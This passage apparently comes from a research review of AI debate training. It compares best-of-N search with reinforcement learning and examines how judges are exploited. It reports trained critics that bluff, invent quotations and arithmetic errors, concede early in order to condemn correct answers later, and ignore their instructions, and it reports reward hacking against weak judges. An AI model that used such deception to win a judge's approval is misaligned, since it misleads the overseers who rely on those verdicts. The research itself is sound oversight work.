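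The same debater on the same topics had mixed effects on models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues then gave five commercial models a false belief about the topic in their instructions. Three moved towards the truth after the debate, most clearly Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The other two moved further away, including GPT-5.2, which fell from 16.7% to 5.6% even though it had gained from debate without the false belief.

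Since the debater was the same, most of the difference must come from the judges, though not necessarily from how well they recognise a refutation. Models without the false beliefs could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had little room to improve. Models with the false beliefs were told both to answer from an assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and a model could reasonably have given more weight to the first.

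The human gain may also come more from information than from refutation. After the debate, Carro and colleagues asked another group of people about a different claim on the same topic. This group's accuracy was 58.4%, almost the same as that of people asked about the debated claim, although it was not significantly better than chance. Someone who learns from a debate that supersonic airliners carried passengers can use that fact to answer other questions about them, but a refutation of one claim would not usually help with other claims.

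## What search suggests about exploration in training

Training could make a refutation common even if search rarely finds it, or it could remove the few refutations a debater already writes. The outcome depends on *exploration*, which is when a model in training tries outputs it rarely or never produced before. Best-of-N sampling shows what a debater can write now, and several training runs since 2024 have tested how well that predicts what it learns to write.

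### Selecting a speech and changing the debater

Best-of-N makes a speech at most N times as likely on one question and leaves the model unchanged for the next. In reinforcement learning, the model typically attempts each question several times, and an update makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. Suppose a critic writes eight critiques. One is a refutation that earns a reward of 1, and the other seven earn 0.2 each. The average is 0.3, so the update pushes the refutation up with a strength of 0.7 and each of the others down with a strength of 0.1. Because the update changes the model's weights, it also affects other questions. A critic that wins by testing a program on negative numbers may start trying unusual inputs on other programs.

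Many such updates can change a speech's probability by much more than a factor of N. A common form of reinforcement learning subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. In the ideal solution, each speech x has a probability proportional to

p₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β),

where p₀(x) is its original probability and r(x) its reward. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models training as a reweighting of this kind, applied to strategies that a model shares across questions. If β is 0.1 and a refutation earns 0.8 more than every other speech, its odds rise by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000. A refutation that starts at one speech in a thousand would end at about 75%, whereas best-of-16 returns it at most 1.6% of the time.

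This solution assumes that training covers every possible speech, but in practice a model learns only from the speeches it samples. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) studies the extreme case, in which every attempt at a problem fails. The rewards are all zero, so the gradient is zero and the model doesn't change. Debate training seldom stalls this way, because judges usually give some speeches higher scores than others. If none of eight critiques is a refutation, the update still favours the one the judge found most convincing, so a critic that never finds the flaw may learn to bluff.

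Training draws far more samples than most searches, but spreads them over many questions. Wells and colleagues ran eight debates on each of 64 maths questions at every step, so a run of 100 steps produced 51,200 debates. If a critic's opening speech has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a refutation, about 51 of the openings in that run would contain one. But the critic writes only eight openings each time a question comes up, so the chance of at least one refutation is 0.8%, about half the chance with best-of-16.

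Whether 51 successes are enough depends on what they have in common. If most come from one habit, such as substituting an answer back into the equation, training on each success makes the model more likely to use that habit on every question. If the success rate rose to 1%, the next 51,200 debates would contain about 500 refutations. But if each success depends on a separate insight into one problem, the model learns much less that it can use on other problems.

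Training may make very rare refutations even rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found this pattern in maths, where the trained model no longer solved some problems that the original model had solved occasionally, because correct attempts were too rare to appear reliably in the groups used for training. If 0.5% of speeches are refutations, 96% of groups of eight contain none. Updates from those groups make other speeches more likely, and because the probabilities must add up to one, refutations will tend to become less likely.

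### Whether training reaches what sampling misses

Researchers disagree about how often reinforcement learning goes beyond what repeated sampling would find. They usually test this by giving the original model many attempts at each problem. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that the original models could already produce the trained models' reasoning, and that training often reduced the set of problems a model could solve with many attempts. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) tested trained models on problems that their base models had failed, and found only modest gains. Several results from 2026 are more favourable to reinforcement learning. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained an agent on questions in which one search supplies the terms for the next. Given 64 attempts at each of 100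 questions, it solved five that the original model had not, and failed one that the original model had solved. The search agent in *KARL* (2026) did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a model that writes formal specifications of programs solved 96.3% of problems after reinforcement learning, while its starting model solved 85.7% with 256 attempts. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, report the largest contrast. Their trained model could solve puzzles from the hardest groups within 16 attempts, while the original model had failed on those groups in all 1,024 attempts.

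These results support Wells and colleagues' argument that training can succeed where a modest search finds nothing. They don't show that training usually succeeds in such cases, and they all come from experiments that used rewards based on reliable checks. Debate is meant to work without such checks.

Abdulsalam and colleagues could see how their model got past its earlier limits because they could check every step it took. The model had to reduce a string of letters to a single letter by applying replacement rules. In its original training, it had seen only one rule applied at a time. Solving the harder puzzles that way would have exceeded its output limit, so it had to combine rules. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it could replace "bae" with "a" in one step. Reinforcement learning first made the single steps more reliable. Combined steps began to increase after about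 5,000 iterations and became more common than single steps by about 12,500. Neither a search over the original model nor a short training run would have given much sign of this change.

A debater could also learn refutation in stages. Suppose refuting a program takes three habits: choosing an unusual input, tracing the code correctly and stating what the program should have returned. If each habit appears independently in a tenth of the debater's speeches, all three appear together in one speech in a thousand. If each habit makes a critique slightly more convincing, training could raise each one's frequency to one half, and 12.5% of speeches would then contain a complete refutation. If only a complete refutation wins, training can't reward partial progress.

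The judge also has to reward careful calculation. In the arc185_d debate, a critic won with an incorrect count of the walker's expected steps. If the judge rewards wrong numbers as much as correct ones, training won't push the critic to calculate more carefully. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes training on a curriculum because the problems that most need new reasoning initially give no useful reward. A debate curriculum might begin with flaws that are easy to find and that the judge can check.

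Abdulsalam and colleagues also tested rejection fine-tuning, which is closer to best-of-N. It keeps a model's successful attempts and trains the model to imitate them. At first the model improved faster than with reinforcement learning, but then it levelled off. It had imitated everything in the successful attempts, including invalid steps.

Reinforcement learning also compares successes with failures. In a group of G attempts with n successes, the push on a feature is proportional to

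k₊/n − k₋/(G − n),

where k₊ and k₋ are the numbers of successes and failures that contain the feature. Suppose a bluff appears in two of four winning critiques and three of four losing ones. The result is 2/4 − 3/4 = −1/4, so training discourages the bluff, whereas imitation would copy it from the two winners. But in a debate, the judge decides which critiques win. If the judge falls for the bluff, it will be more common among the winners, and the same comparison will reinforce it.

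### Extrapolating from the slope

Arcadia Alignment concludes that best-of-N can serve as a proxy for training because it applies enough pressure to show where training is heading, even though training would go further. Best-of-N uses only about as many samples as one training step, and models are trained for many steps. But Arcadia Alignment argues that selection changes the proposer's win rate by more than 20 percentage points, far more than one small update would. In some settings, best-of-10 is also enough to raise the win rate while accuracy falls.

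They therefore expect the slope of accuracy against win rate to carry over to training better than the accuracy itself. Suppose selection raises a proposer's win rate from 50% to 70% and its accuracy from 40% to 52%. Accuracy rises by 0.6 points for each point of win rate, so if training raised the win rate to 85%, the same slope would predict an accuracy of 61%. The 52% depends partly on where the search stopped, whereas the slope shows whether accuracy rises with win rate.

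The argument relies on Gao and colleagues' work on imperfect scorers. As Arcadia Alignment read it, best-of-N and reinforcement learning follow similar curves, and reinforcement learning goes further along them. But in Gao and colleagues' curves, true quality can rise and then fall, so improvement between N = 1 and N = 10 is weak evidence about a long training run.

A second player makes the slope harder to interpret, and Arcadia Alignment calls the correspondence "subtle in the two-player regime". Gao and colleagues' scorer stayed fixed, so a higher score always meant more success against the same standard. In a debate, the proposer's win rate also depends on the critic. In the small tree with programs A and B, replacing the unoptimised critic with a best-of-2 critic lowers the proposer's win rate from 62.5% to 57%, but the proposer's accuracy stays at 75%. If both players improve at the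 same rate, the win rate may not change.

The search curve also depends on how n and m are raised relative to each other. Arcadia Alignment could raise them together, as if the proposer and critic improved at the same rate, but in training the players may improve at different rates. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* measured this by pairing versions of each player with opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. The proposer seemed to improve until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic only until about 25%. A search that strengthened both players equally would have followed a different path from training, possibly with a different slope.

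### What trained debaters learned

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues' debaters explored little at each turn. The debater being trained wrote two opening speeches and then two second speeches for each opening, for a total of six speeches and four complete debates. An opening's value was the judge's average final confidence in the debater's answer across the debates that followed from it.

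The researchers then used a form of preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two outputs. The ordinary version records only which output won. Theirs also used the size of the difference, with a target preference for the first speech of

1/(1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂))),

where r₁ and r₂ are the values of the two speeches. With values of 0.7 and 0.6, the model should prefer the first speech about 67% of the time. A narrow win therefore teaches it less than a decisive one.

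The trained debater beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates, and judge accuracy rose by four percentage points. The consultants also became more persuasive, with the judge siding with them 50% of the time, up from 36%, but judge accuracy did not improve. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 had beaten the same model without search 77.4% of the time. The models and judges were different, but a debater evidently doesn't need many samples per turn to become much more persuasive if it keeps what it learns.

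Arnesen and colleagues collected about 15,000 speeches in each of two rounds. The debater trained in the first round wrote the speeches for the second, but the second round of training restarted from the same starting version and used both sets. Training mainly made the debaters quote more, and the starting version already quoted. The trained debaters' refutations seemed to affect few verdicts. On this evidence, training made a useful existing habit more common, much as search had done in the earlier story debates.

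Wells and colleagues let the proposer choose its own answer and trained both players on maths problems. With a weak judge, the proposer's accuracy rose more than when they trained a proposer against the judge alone, but less than when the reward was based on the true answers. The comparison used one random seed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* adds that the starting model had already mastered much of the dataset, which may be why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to work within that limit.

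A critic trained with two turns learned to attack correct solutions harshly. It also learned to agree in the first turn that a correct solution appeared correct, then condemn it in the second. A search that picks each speech separately would probably never find this trick, because agreeing with the proposer lowers the critic's score when the first speech is chosen. Training could find it because the critic was rewarded for the final verdict, so it could concede in one speech to win with the next.

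*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trained a stronger model on harder maths problems. The proposer's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without a critic. Training with true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed

(74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident. They had treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent evidence. The figures combine four debate runs with different settings and three runs without a critic, while the result with true answers comes from a single run.

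The peaks also came from different points in training, and the researchers located them using true answers, which a developer would not have on hard questions. Accuracy after the peak therefore matters more than the peak itself. It stayed near its peak with a critic, but without one it fell as the judge's approval rose.

### The critic helps and can also do harm

Google DeepMind researchers confirmed in training Arcadia Alignment's finding that a critic can limit judge exploitation. When they trained the proposer alone, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge kept working through the solution and the objections, and it could tell correct answers from wrong ones for much longer.

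The results for optimising the critic are harder to reconcile. In search, there was little difference between a best-of-10 critic and an unoptimised one, whereas in training a frozen critic brought no benefit. Yet a critic trained without a length limit won almost every debate by writing long critiques. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed.

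A critic that almost always wins leaves the proposer with little to learn from. Suppose the judge approves correct solutions 5% of the time and wrong ones 3%. Correct solutions still have an advantage of two percentage points, but the reward is an average of only eight verdicts, so chance alone would typically move it by six to eight points. The researchers restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, but a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

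Arcadia Alignment's search was unlikely to reveal this problem, because they asked the model for one to three paragraphs and could select only from the 50 critiques it had written. Training can make critiques longer at every update until they are unlike any in the original pool. So although the null result for an optimised critic shows that moderate selection did little harm, a critic may still be unsafe to train without limits.

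The critic learned to find some real defects. One of its two main strategies was to point out steps the proposer had skipped or claims it had not justified, which refutes the argument even when the final answer is right. The other was to quibble about the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether a number had to be real or could be complex. With a weaker judge, the critic relied mostly on bluffs, including invented quotations from the solution.

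The researchers accept some dishonesty from the critic because developers would keep only the proposer's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, a misleading critique is tolerable if it pushes the proposer towards correct and clearly explained solutions. It is still a problem for anyone who hopes debate will train models to explain reliably what is wrong with an answer.

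Instructions had less influence after training than they do in a search. In one version, the critic was told to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws. It often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did and behaved much like a critic with more adversarial instructions. Proposers told to give wrong answers also learned to ignore that instruction and reached similar peak accuracy to the others. A best-of-N result can therefore depend heavily on a prompt whose effect training would largely remove. But training doesn't remove the effect of every bad instruction. A critic told to mislead the weakened judge went on inventing arithmetic errors because the judge kept believing them.

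To find out what limited the critic, the researchers froze the proposer's solutions and used true answers to train critics in two ways. They rewarded one critic for classifying each solution correctly, and it learned to do this reasonably well. They trained the other to convince the judge of the correct verdict, including when the solution was right, and it improved only slowly. The model could therefore often learn to recognize a wrong solution, but it did not readily learn to persuade the judge.

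The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy or too resistant to change. Limited exploration could also be part of the explanation. A critic can recognise a wrong answer with one correct decision, but to refute it, the critic must write an argument that identifies the flaw in terms the judge can follow. If the critic seldom wrote such arguments, training would have had few to reinforce. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the researchers did not examine its transcripts in detail.

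### Reading a search curve

If a best-of-N curve rises because search selects more refutations, that is good evidence that exploration won't be the main obstacle in training. Suppose 40% of the critiques chosen by best-of-10 contain a real counterexample. Best-of-10 selection can make an output at most ten times as likely, so at least 4% of the critic's ordinary critiques must contain one. At a rate of 4%, a group of eight critiques would include a counterexample about 28% of the time, which is often enough for training to learn from, provided the judge rewards it.

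A rise in accuracy alone shows only that the original model can produce something useful, which in story debates could be a better quotation. For Arcadia Alignment's solution curves, the proposer could already solve each question some of the time, so the curves also can't show whether training would find solutions that the model had never written.

When a curve is flat at N = 4 or N = 16, refutations may be rare or absent. If they occur in one speech in a thousand, even a perfect scorer could raise the rate at which the debater presents them by only 0.3 or 1.5 percentage points, so the curve would look much as it would if the debater never wrote any. The difference matters for training. A large training run would sample some of the rare refutations and might build on them, but if there were none, it would need some intermediate success before it could produce any. Researchers could distinguish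 the two cases by sampling thousands of speeches on a few questions and checking every one, including those the scorer rejected. Kenton and colleagues' flat result comes from best-of-4, which is too small a search to distinguish them.

Failed training runs can be just as ambiguous. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on a form of debate in which a prover divides a claim into smaller claims and an estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover is rewarded for exposing the estimator's mistakes, but its behaviour barely changed, and its rewards stayed near or below zero. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives of the game and what gradient-based training can learn. But their main model had only one billion parameters, and they updated the prover only about 20 times in a run of 100 iterations. They also saw little improvement with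 models of three and eight billion parameters. The prover may have lacked ability or training, so the result is weak evidence that training could not have produced better debating strategies.

If the win rate rises while accuracy falls, the scorer is the most likely cause. In that case, search has found a new wrong answer or misleading speech that the judge rates highly. Arcadia Alignment saw this pattern on programming problems without a critic, and the Google DeepMind researchers later saw it when they trained a proposer without one. More exploration would probably make the problem worse, because the scorer would have more chances to pick a bad candidate.

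Adding more judges may not fix this either. Carro and colleagues tested panels of model judges that voted or discussed their verdicts, and none of the methods significantly improved the group's accuracy, even with more judges. Weighted voting did raise people's accuracy, from 45.8% to 65.3%. If the models on a panel share a blind spot, a debater can learn to exploit it no matter how many of them vote.

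Search can also find better lies, as Khan and colleagues suggested about their consultants. Persuasiveness can therefore rise even when exploration mainly helps the dishonest side, and researchers need separate persuasiveness curves for correct and incorrect answers to detect this.

Training may spread these lies more easily than refutations. When the Google DeepMind researchers trained on only a fifth of their problems, models rewarded for true answers did much worse on new problems than on the training problems. Models rewarded by the judge showed a much smaller gap in reward, although their accuracy on new problems also suffered. The researchers infer that convincing a judge generalises more easily than solving maths problems, perhaps because a judge makes similar mistakes on many questions. A debater can often reuse a bluff almost word for word. It can also reuse a method for finding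 refutations, but seldom a refutation itself, because each one usually has to fit a particular answer.
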